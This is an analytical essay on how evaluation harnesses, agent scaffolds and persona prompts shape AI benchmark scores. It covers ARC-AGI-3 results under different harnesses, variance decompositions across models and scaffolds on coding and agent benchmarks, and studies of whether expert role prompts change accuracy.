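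The bottom row is harder to explain with the same diagnosis, however. If Astra wrote little or no private reasoning there, the adapter had almost none to retain, and most of its 61-point lead would have to come from how it handles long histories. OpenAI reported its July gain for both settings together, so that result doesn't show which matters more.

### OpenAI's argument and ARC Prize's

OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they reply, and it leaves this reasoning in the conversation history. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, work the same way. OpenAI therefore argues that the official harness removed something Sol had learned to rely on and caused much of the model's apparent confusion. OpenAI says any customer of its programming interface (API) can use both settings, and it recommends comparing models with them switched on. Harding and Sharadin's preference for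 testing each model in the setup that suits it best supports this recommendation.

ARC Prize wants every provider's model to have the same minimal interface, so that a difference in scores can't come from a difference in memory software. It says the Standard harness provides all the information a player needs and lets the model choose what to write down. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it expects a future AGI to manage under these conditions. On this view, writing useful notes is part of what the benchmark tests.

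Astra was good at it. It wrote its notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which recorded a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms.

ARC Prize had a further reason to distrust elaborate harnesses. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that on a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no special harness and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions, so almost any model would get a perfect score with it.

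The Provider Adapter is different because it contains no knowledge of the games. François Chollet, one of ARC Prize's founders, accepted this distinction when he replied to OpenAI in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark while allowing general API settings that every customer can use. He saw "a potential parity issue" if providers use different settings, but thought it acceptable as long as evaluators report the settings and the cost.

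One problem with treating the Standard harness as neutral is that identical treatment may not affect all providers equally. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already had. If so, Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% are less comparable than they appear.

The comparison with people is also a problem. ARC Prize's policy is to try to "replicate the exact same testing procedure for all test-takers", human or AI. But a person who worked out the bridge on one move still remembered it on the next. In this respect, the Provider Adapter is closer to what the human testers had. ARC Prize could reply that the model is free to put all its reasoning into the visible reply, where the harness would keep it. That is true, but it means that the Standard harness partly measures how well a model abandons a trained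 habit in response to one sentence in a prompt. Someone interested in general intelligence may well want to measure that, but it matters much less to a firm that plans to use Astra through OpenAI's API with both settings on.

ARC Prize now reports both scores and names the harness used for each. It says the Standard score is for comparing models under the same conditions, while the adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its provider designed for it.

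### Where each organisation would draw the boundary

Under Harding and Sharadin's fixed-point rule, whatever evaluators always hold fixed is part of the model. OpenAI's recommended evaluations always have retained reasoning and compaction on. For an evaluator who follows that advice, "GPT-6 Astra" is the weights plus those two features, and it scores 99.9%. ARC Prize switches the features on and off while keeping the weights the same, so for ARC Prize they are test conditions rather than part of the model, and Astra has two scores.

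The fixed-point rule gives a stranger result for the period before September, when ARC Prize ran its official tests only in the Standard harness. That harness always discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so under the rule, the discarding was part of GPT-5.6 Sol as ARC Prize tested it. OpenAI in effect complained that ARC Prize had held the wrong thing fixed. The rule can't settle who was right, because it takes the evaluators' habits as given.

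If "model" means only the weights and architecture, both scores belong to systems that share one model. It is still exact to say that the model scores 62.7% on these games in the Standard harness at maximum effort and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter at high effort. The adapter claim is harder to specify exactly because OpenAI's servers do the compaction and store the hidden reasoning, and the company could change either without changing the weights. Someone who repeats the test next year might unknowingly use a different harness.

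The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicted that the boundary between model and harness would move. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside technique for GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. ARC Prize expected the best general ideas from harnesses to end up behind the API in the same way. One such idea is a searchable record of everything so far. When OpenAI launched Astra, it announced an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. Customers may soon regard this feature as part of Astra.

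### Comparing 99.9% with 7.8%

A table in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. OpenAI explained in a footnote that it had changed two settings for Astra's run, but not that the figures for Sol and Opus 5 came from the Standard harness. The technology news site TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the comparison had spread widely. TNW's own launch coverage had repeated it.

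With the Standard harness for both models, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a lead of about 55 points. The mixed comparison makes the lead look like 92 points. A fair comparison in the adapter would need a score for Sol on the semi-private games with the same settings. The nearest available score is Sol's 38.3% from July, which would put Astra's lead at around 60 points, but that score is from the public games.

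It isn't clear how scores on the public games translate to the semi-private games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder. Sol's two scores with the official harness (13.3% public, 7.8% semi-private) fit the paper's description better. Still, Astra is far ahead of Sol on any reasonable comparison, and Sol's July result suggests that the two settings alone don't produce near-perfect play.

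A similar mix-up had already happened in July, when The Decoder reported that Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol's score came from the public games, with the two settings. Opus 5's came from the semi-private games, which are used for all official scores, with the Standard harness. The two scores therefore don't show which model is better.

TNW concluded that an assembled system had scored 99.9%, while the product on sale was a model. The first claim is correct, but the second is less convincing because OpenAI sells access to the settings along with the weights, and ChatGPT subscribers never get the weights without those settings.

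The claim that Astra has caught up with people also depends on the harness. ARC Prize found that Astra, run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize calls this a milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

### Programs that the human testers did not have

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness Fox and colleagues built at Duke. After every move, PRO-LONG adds the board, the action and the result to a text file. The model can search the file with a text-search command or with Python programs it writes, so it can find a detail from thousands of lines earlier without having the whole history in its input.

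Fox and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% on the public games with ordinary coding tools, and 41.2% when it also had the log. When it could only read the log, it scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised this to 27.2%, adding Python raised it to 38.3%, and the ability to write and edit files added the last 2.9 points. GPT-5.5's official score, on the semi-private games and without any of these tools, was 0.4%.

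In one game, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 wrote a simulation of the game and a program that searched it for routes, some of them more than 50 moves long. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on all five runs, against an average of 34.2% without the log. Only moves in the real game count, so the program could try any number of routes in the simulation. This closely resembles the case of a model that writes its own chess program, except that GPT-5.5 first had to work out the rules of the game.

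Astra did much the same in PRO-LONG. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program for navigation, then programs for combat and for the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize said that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratchpad, and that readers should therefore treat these results as "the combined performance of the model and its tools".

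That standard separates PRO-LONG from the Provider Adapter, because the testers had no search program but did remember their own reasoning. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since no person could recall a long game as exactly as a log file records it.

PRO-LONG also weakens ARC Prize's early evidence that harnesses don't carry over to other games. With the newer model Claude Fable 5 and a limit of 2,000 actions per game, it averaged 97.4% across the 25 public games, counting the better of up to two runs on each. A zero on any game would have capped the average at 96%, so it must have scored above zero on the game where the earlier Duke harness had failed completely. Its developers could study all the public games, so this doesn't prove that PRO-LONG works on unseen ones. But they also tested it on NetHack, a long, difficult dungeon game, where GPT-5.6 played five games in a row on each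 trial. The best of the five scores averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

Strands Agents, a vendor of software for building agents, claims an even higher ARC-AGI-3 score. Its *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the vendor's own harness, which builds on PRO-LONG, and contrasts this with Opus 5's official 30.16%. But Strands Agents also says that its agent wrote 734 scripts "across 25 games", and only the public set has 25 games, so the two scores come from different games as well as different harnesses. Outsiders can't compare the results game by game to check how much each difference contributed, because ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results only for the public set, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes.

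## Coding and agent benchmarks: dividing a score between model and scaffold

ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra show that changing the scaffold can greatly change one model's result. They can't show whether the same change would help another model equally, because that requires testing at least two models with two scaffolds. Several groups have run such comparisons, mostly on programming and office tasks. In some results the scaffold matters far more than the model, and in others it hardly matters.

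### The crossed design

In a crossed design, an evaluator runs every model in every scaffold on every task. She can then write the result y of model m in scaffold S on task t as a sum:

y(m, S, t) = μ + α_m + β_S + τ_t + (αβ)_mS + (ατ)_mt + (βτ)_St + ε

Here μ is the overall average, α_m is how far model m lies above or below that average across all scaffolds and tasks, β_S is the same for scaffold S, and τ_t is how easy task t is. The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, (αβ)_mS is what model m gains or loses in scaffold S beyond what the separate model and scaffold terms predict. ε is whatever is left over, including luck on a particular run.

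Take two invented models and two invented scaffolds, with scores averaged over many tasks:

| | Generic scaffold | Tuned scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Model B | 55 | 60 | 57.5 |
| Average | 52.5 | 65 | 58.75 |

Model A's average score is 1.25 points above the overall average of 58.75, and the tuned scaffold's is 6.25 points above it. If the two effects added up, A would score 58.75 + 1.25 + 6.25 = 66.25 in the tuned scaffold. It scores 70, so the interaction is +3.75 points. The same calculation gives +3.75 for B in the generic scaffold and −3.75 for the other two combinations. The interaction is large enough to reverse the ranking, with B leading by 5 points in the generic scaffold and A leading by 10 in the tuned one.

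Suppose the extra 3.75 points arise because the tuned scaffold requires file edits in a format that A's developer used in training. It would be odd to credit them to the model, since A doesn't have them in the generic scaffold, or to the scaffold, since B gains only 5 points from the change while A gains 20. The points depend on the fit between A and the tuned scaffold, like the paired dispositions that Martin described, and would disappear if the evaluator replaced either one.

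Even the part of the score labelled "model" depends on which scaffolds are in the table. If the evaluator adds another generic scaffold on which A again scores 50 and B scores 55, both average 56.7 and A loses its lead, even though neither model has changed. Adding one more scaffold with the same scores puts B ahead.

Researchers often report shares of variance instead of points. Squaring the effects in the example gives 1.25² ≈ 1.6 for the model (3% of the total), 6.25² ≈ 39.1 for the scaffold (71%) and 3.75² ≈ 14.1 for the interaction (26%).

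An evaluator comparing scaffolds also has to decide what counts as part of the scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares scaffolds on medical tasks, keeps the tasks, model version, serving software, context window and deadline fixed, but runs each scaffold as its developers released it. Prompts, tool formats and retry rules therefore count as part of the scaffold.

### Two grids with opposite results

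In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the model when the models are about equally strong. Much of their evidence comes from the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, which give an agent a real software project and a description of a problem, then use hidden tests to check its changes to the code.

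They cite a leaderboard by the company Morph on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. That 9.5-point gap is nearly twice the 4.9 points separating the six leading models in the standard scaffold.

However, a scaffold can change scores greatly without changing how models rank. The same authors report figures from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which runs many models in shared scaffolds. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% in a specialised coding scaffold to 34% in a general one, and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Sonnet led by 22 in both scaffolds. But OpenAI's o4-mini lost almost 48 points, so the general scaffold did not affect every model equally.

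Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in each of three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, running each combination twice. Changing the scaffold changed GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5 points each. Changing the model within a scaffold changed the score by at most 5 points. The variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models, with the interaction between model and scaffold counted in both variances.

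In comparisons of each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds, the models' order reversed in six of nine cases. But three of those reversals involve a gap of half a point, which is one extra success in 200 attempts.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result on a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. They ran three models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks. Scores for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by less than two points between scaffolds, and Inkling's varied by 7.5. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7%, the scaffold for 0.3% and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.4%. The remaining 65% was specific to a task and a run.

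These percentages make the scaffold look less important than it is. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so most of the variance comes from differences in task difficulty and from chance. In the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 58% of attempts succeeded, which gives individual results a variance of about 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.24. The scaffolds' average success rates have a variance of only about 0.0017. Scaffolds that moved one model's score by 13 points would therefore account for just 0.7% of the variance on the scale that Dan and colleagues used. Even a share of 0.3% can include differences that matter to a buyer.

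The two experiments still give different results if we apply the formula only to the nine average scores in each. In the earlier experiment, the scaffold then accounts for about 88% of the variation, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%. In the experiment on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the scaffold accounts for about 9%, the model for 80% and the interaction for 11%.

Much of this difference comes from which models and scaffolds the researchers chose to combine. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a public leaderboard and built three scaffolds that differed widely. Their minimal scaffold didn't retry after a tool failed, while their full one checked the work at every step and could return to an earlier state. Dan and colleagues used three scaffolds that developers already use, and one of their models was clearly weaker than the other two. GLM-5.3 and Kimi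 K3 also solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a better scaffold to help.

Neither experiment gives a general answer to how much of a score is due to the scaffold, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues say their ratio isn't universal. Their experiment is closer to the situation of a firm choosing between two leading models for a scaffold it has yet to write. The other experiment is closer to that of a firm choosing between a strong and a weak model, with several good scaffolds available.

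### Whether the problem fades as models improve

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered the prediction that a better model would need less help from its scaffold. GAIA's questions require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. He ran five models in three scaffolds on 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, with up to three attempts at each.

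One scaffold was ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out. In the third, the model took three roles in turn: it planned, acted and rated the progress so far.

On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank as predicted, from 25 points for Anthropic's smallest model, Haiku 4.5, to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus 4.7, the strongest model, had the largest gap, scoring 56% in ReAct and 84% in the three-role scaffold. These figures exclude attempts affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's servers. Counting those attempts as failures would halve the gap for Opus on the harder questions to 14 points.

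The three-role scaffold clearly beat ReAct on the harder questions for all three Claude models, but not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer who had tested only Claude models might have recommended the scaffold to users of any model.

The roles may not have made the difference. ReAct had a web browser, whereas the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore measure the tools and the loop together. For Opus, the other two scaffolds beat ReAct by similar margins in his statistical model, so the tools may explain much of the gap.

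In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) found better support for the hope that harnesses will matter less as models improve. They tested ten models in each of seven harnesses on 274 tasks, such as cleaning sales data or updating a set of records, and ran each combination once. Models with higher average scores generally varied less between harnesses. Nine of the models varied by 5 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in the OpenCode harness and 25.9 in Goose.

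But those scores give partial credit for finished parts of a task. When Yao and colleagues counted only fully correct work, scores for even their strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied by 9 points between harnesses. GAIA also gives no partial credit, which may partly explain why Starace's gaps stayed so large.

Their results contain many interactions like the one in the invented example. Kimi K3 scored 60.0 in Claude Code, about 7 points below what its own average and Claude Code's average would predict. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat Kimi K3 by 8.7 points in Claude Code but lost to it by 3 in a harness called OpenClaw. The order was steadier at the top, with GPT-5.6 Sol first in six of the seven harnesses.

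### Equal averages, different tasks

All these comparisons use averages, which can hide a large scaffold effect. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied CORE-Bench, in which an agent has to reproduce a result from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks in each of two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, so the formula would give a scaffold effect of zero for this model. But the two scaffolds led to different outcomes on 12 tasks, with six solved only in CORE-Agent and six only in OpenCode.

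Some of those 12 might also have changed if the researchers had run the same scaffold twice. The reasoning settings differed too, since Opus used extended reasoning in OpenCode but not in CORE-Agent. The run records still suggest that scaffolds change how a model works. GPT-5.4 read its answer off an image of a chart in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent but in only 1% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Reading a chart worked well after the original code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on that code.

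At the same reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of the tasks when run in CORE-Agent and 94.9% in Codex CLI. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent, more than it solved in Claude Code or OpenCode, so GPT-5.4's lower score there is not enough to show that CORE-Agent is a poor scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that model and scaffold effects are "not cleanly separable".

For a firm that needs an agent to reproduce one kind of analysis, results on individual tasks matter more than the average score. The firm could use both scaffolds if it could tell which answer to trust.

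### Work that the scaffold does itself

Sometimes the model's share of the variance is zero because the scaffold leaves the model nothing important to decide. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) report this result for a benchmark they built, where an agent has to download several pages of trade records from an unreliable server, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the result.

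The paper distinguishes three levels of scaffolding. At level 0, the scaffold retries failed requests, fetches every page, removes duplicates and submits the records. At level 1, the scaffold still does the mechanical work, but the model decides whether to retry or skip after a fault. At level 2, the model makes all of these decisions and writes out the records itself.

At level 0, seven models submitted identical, fully correct data on a test with duplicate records. On the benchmark's published leaderboard, which used this kind of scaffold, a script with no language model scored 96.8, compared with 97.5 for Claude. At level 2, four of the seven models scored 100% on the duplicates test, but GPT-4o scored 40%, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0%.

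A model can score zero even if it can get most of the data. Llama obtained about 83% of the records at level 1 but submitted an empty file at level 2. A model's score therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts writing the file as part of the task. Level 1 could have separated good decisions from clerical failure, but the only decision left to the models was whether to skip. No model skipped in any of 120 runs, so that decision provided no information.

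Zhang, Motaali and colleagues propose that a score supports a claim about a model only if the model makes every decision that the benchmark is meant to measure. If the scaffold makes some of those decisions, the benchmark's developers can either return them to the model or report the score as that of a system. By this rule, a chess score earned with an engine supports no claim about the language model, because the engine chooses the moves.

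### How often scaffolds agree on the best model

A buyer comparing models wants to know whether their ranking would hold in another scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated this for nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Its measure of agreement is close to 1 when two scaffolds rank the models in the same order and close to 0 when the orders have little in common. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds and the others had three. For Online-Mind2Web, the plausible range is 0.004 to 0.577.

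The figure for CORE-Bench can be high even though the order of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 depended on the scaffold. Hardy and colleagues' data covered 34 models on CORE-Bench, counting different reasoning settings separately. When some models are much better than others, almost any scaffold will put them in roughly the right order. A few strong models are harder to order, and buyers are usually choosing between those.

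Adding more tasks doesn't solve this problem. Let σ²_M be the variance between models and σ²_MS the variance of the interaction between model and scaffold. With an unlimited number of tasks and n scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MS/n).

The scaffold's average effect is left out of the calculation because it raises or lowers every model's score equally. If the variance between models is 4 and the model-scaffold interaction variance is 12, the reliability of a test in one scaffold can't exceed 4/(4 + 12) = 0.25, however many tasks it has. With six scaffolds, the limit rises to 4/(4 + 12/6), or about 0.67. On the nine real benchmarks, an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10.

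Rankings of complete systems were much more reliable (0.935 to 0.994) than rankings of models (0.148 to 0.841). If Opus in Claude Code and Opus in OpenCode are separate entries, the interaction between model and scaffold is a real difference between them and no longer a source of error.

### Scores at unequal cost

None of the crossed experiments gave every scaffold the same amount of money or computation. They usually limited time or steps instead, and scaffolds can use very different amounts of money and computation within the same limit. The fullest scaffold that Zhang, Xu and colleagues built had the same 50 steps as the minimal one but also checked its work at each step, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation.

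A scaffold that costs more to run doesn't always perform better. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much to run in a harness called Nanobot as in OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks in full. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, although its scores were only 1.5 points apart. Dan and colleagues concluded that for these models the scaffold affects cost more than accuracy.

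### What a leaderboard could report

The simplest remedy is to run every model in one common scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this as a valid comparison, but only for the scaffold used. In the invented example, B wins if the evaluator picks the generic scaffold and A wins if she picks the tuned one. Using a common scaffold takes little work and works well when the models' scores are far apart, but it is least reliable when they are close. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that Claude beat GPT on a set of command-line tasks in one third-party harness and lost to it in three others, by as much as 30 points.

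Harding and Sharadin's approach would compare A's 70 with B's 60, using the best scaffold found for each. Finding that scaffold takes a search, because a company's own product isn't always the best one for its model. In the same comparison, GPT never got its highest score in OpenAI's Codex. Starace notes that METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the rest.

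When an evaluator tries several harnesses, the highest score also partly reflects luck. Yao and colleagues therefore chose a harness for each model on one set of tasks and tested the choice on another. Compared with using one shared harness, this changed average scores by at most 0.14 points but raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points. An evaluator who chooses the best harness and reports its score on the same tasks would probably see a larger gain than a customer will get.

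Another option is to run several scaffolds and report the spread, which in the example would be 50 to 70 for A and 55 to 60 for B. A buyer can see from this that A could be better but depends more on its scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in two scaffolds and counting how often the ranking reverses. Starace thinks even one alternative scaffold would show whether a result is fragile. The main drawback is that each added scaffold requires another full run of the benchmark. The choice of scaffolds also affects the spread, and a deliberately poor one can make any model look fragile. Scaffolds that customers actually run would be more informative.

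A leaderboard could also rank only systems. Dan and colleagues do this in their main results, listing each model with its reasoning effort and scaffold. For example, Opus 5 at extra-high effort in Claude Code solved 99.4% of the tasks. That entry is right for someone who wants to buy that product, but much less useful to a researcher comparing this year's models with last year's.

For claims about models, testing with several realistic scaffolds and reporting the spread in scores seems the best of these options, because the spread shows how much the claim depends on the scaffold, and readers may use a different one. If the budget covers only one scaffold, its name should be stated with the claim.

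Zhang, Xu and colleagues also want every submission to include a "Harness Card". It would describe the computing environment and limits, the tools, how the scaffold manages the model's input, its rules for retrying, logging, checks on the output, and when a person has to approve an action. With two such cards, a reader could see that one agent retries after errors and the other doesn't, but couldn't tell how many points the retries were worth unless someone had run both models with and without them.

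## Expert personas: does a role prompt change what a model can do?

One of the easiest changes a developer can make to a scaffold is to add a sentence to the prompt. Prompting guides often recommend one that gives the model a job, such as "You are a world-class physicist." If the model then does better on a physics test, the sentence may have added an ability, selected one that the weights already supported, or only changed how the answers sound.

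Telling a model that it is a physicist can't add anything to its weights, and the prompt contains no physics. More plausibly, the role could select from what the model has already learned. The training text includes physics by professionals and by people who half remember it from school, and the role might make the output more like the professionals'. If the role changed only style, it would affect the vocabulary, length or layout of the answers but not how many were right.

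Questions with one checkable answer are useful for testing whether a persona changes what a model can do, because a confident tone doesn't affect the score. On open-ended tasks, a judge rates the whole answer, so a persona could raise the rating by improving either the content or the presentation.

### Expert roles and right answers

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, tested Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Their prompts included the words "If you were a {persona}, which answer would you choose?" For high-school computer science, for example, the persona could be an expert in that subject, in another science or in an unrelated field such as history. Across MMLU as a whole, the model scored highest when the persona was an expert in the exact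 subject and lowest when it was an expert in an unrelated field.

This result doesn't show that the expert role raised the score. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 papers on role prompts and pointed out that this experiment had no run without a persona. Its neutral condition used roles such as "student" and "average person", which may lower a score. The ranking would be the same if the right expert role had no effect and all the other roles lowered the score.

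Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, included the missing control, a prompt with no role. They tested nine open models on 2,410 MMLU questions with this prompt and with 162 roles, from lawyer to mother. None of the roles did significantly better than the control, and some did worse. Roles from the same field as the question did only about 0.4 percentage points better than other roles.

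Zheng and colleagues also picked whichever role did best on each question, which raised accuracy considerably. They concluded that for each question, some role leads to the right answer. But 162 roles give the model 162 attempts at each question, and someone guessing at random among four options that many times would almost certainly be right at least once. The gain is only useful if a developer can tell in advance which role to use, and most of the selection methods Zheng and colleagues tried did little better than choosing a role at random.

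Any change in a prompt's wording can shift a model's score slightly, so *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) uses paraphrases of "helpful assistant" as control roles. The differences in score between these paraphrases show the effect of wording alone, and a role has an effect of its own only if it changes the score by more than that.

Later work mostly agrees with Zheng and colleagues. In December 2025, Savir Basil, Ina Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School published *Playing Pretend*, with the subtitle "Expert personas don't improve factual accuracy". Luz de Araujo and colleagues got a slightly more favourable result with nine open models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. They measured the advantage of a role p on a task T as

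Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T),

where M is accuracy and ∅ means no role. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, this difference was positive or statistically insignificant on 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did best. As an expert in a fairly specific field, such as real analysis instead of mathematics in general, it improved on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. Gemma-2-27B, given an even narrower speciality, got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

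Expert roles sometimes raise accuracy, but it is harder to say that expertise is the reason. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried prompts with irrelevant details, such as "Your favorite color is green", and these could lower a model's score by almost 30 points. That figure comes from the worst irrelevant role in a group, so the usual effect was smaller. Still, if a favourite colour can change a maths score, attributing a gain of a few points to expertise requires a careful control.

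In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that expert roles lowered overall accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0% with a minimal role and 66.3% with a long one. One of their examples asks for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a role, Mistral-7B correctly reasoned that only a double one falls short, so the answer is 35/36. With a maths expert role, it wrongly counted nine outcomes below 3. Hu and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that the role activates instruction-following at the expense of factual recall.

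### A survey that found large gains

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reached a much more positive conclusion in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They ran 20 models on seven benchmarks, comparing expert roles with two prompts that had no role: the bare question, and the question plus "Let's think step by step." The role prompts beat the better of these two in about two-thirds of model-benchmark combinations, by up to 44 points.

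The two-thirds figure is weaker evidence than it looks. For each open-weight model, Khan and colleagues tried two predefined roles in three positions in the prompt and reported only the best of the six results. If all eight prompts were equally good and their scores differed only by independent luck, a role prompt would get the top score six times in eight, or 75% of the time. Scores for similarly worded prompts probably rise and fall together, which would lower that figure, so there may be a real effect in the results. But a win rate of two-thirds can't establish one, and Khan and colleagues didn't run paired significance tests.

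Gemma3-12b's 44-point gain on AQuA-RAT, a set of five-option algebra problems, needs a different explanation. The model scored 20.9% on the bare question, 23.2% with the step-by-step prompt and 67.3% with a role. Random guessing would give 20%. Yet the same model scored over 85% on grade-school maths problems without any role. On a four-option reading test, it scored 23.7% on the bare question, about half the score of the much smaller Gemma2-2b.

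Gemma3-12b's low scores without the role prompt probably understate its grasp of algebra and reading. Perhaps the model didn't state its answer in a form the scoring program could find, or picked a letter without any working, and the role prompt happened to fix this. Such a fix would be useful to a developer, but it wouldn't improve the model's mathematical ability.

GPT-4o-mini scored 69.3% on AQuA-RAT with the better no-role prompt and 78.7% with its best expert prompt. When Khan and colleagues replaced "expert" with "amateur", the score fell by about 6% but stayed around 4 or 5 points above the no-role score. Claimed expertise can't explain that remaining gain, because the prompt no longer claimed any.

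### Roles that know less

A role can lower a score much more easily than raise one. Salewski and colleagues had ChatGPT describe 196 types of car in 45 words each, without naming them, and then used an image classifier to match photographs to the descriptions. Accuracy was about 4% when ChatGPT wrote as a 2-year-old and 54.9% when it wrote as a 20-year-old. In the younger role, it described different cars in much the same words, so the classifier had little to distinguish them by. The Wharton researchers found that roles such as a toddler also tended to reduce accuracy on factual questions.

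A persona can lower a model's score for reasons other than missing knowledge. When Khan and colleagues prompted Gemma2-9b to act as a poet, its score on AQuA-RAT, a five-option multiple-choice algebra test, fell from 55.5% to 3.9%. Random guessing would score about 20%, so most of the replies probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read.

If roles can lower scores but seldom raise them, a persona seems to limit how much of a model's capability is used without adding to it, and removing the persona restores full performance. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, models without a role missed more than a quarter of the questions. That left plenty of room for improvement, so easy tests alone don't explain the lack of gains.

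On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model succeeded when it described a car vaguely, because it was supposed to describe the car as a 2-year-old would. The toddler persona's low score therefore doesn't reflect a failed attempt, and an evaluator who wanted to know whether ChatGPT can describe cars would have to discard those outputs.

But a role can limit a model very little. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on questions about short texts. They prompted the models to answer as a typical 10-to-11-year-old and added that "The student may not always answer correctly." The pupils in their main comparison group averaged 68.7%, while GPT-5.4 in the role of a pupil scored 97.4%. Balog and Bakken don't report a no-role score in this comparison, but the maximum is 100%, so the role can't have lowered GPT-5.4's score by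 more than 2.6 points.

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls this problem "competence leakage", where a model playing a beginner reveals knowledge or reasoning the beginner shouldn't have. This matters to people who use simulated pupils to train teachers or test tutoring software. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) points out that developers usually train models to succeed at tasks, which is the opposite of what these roles require.

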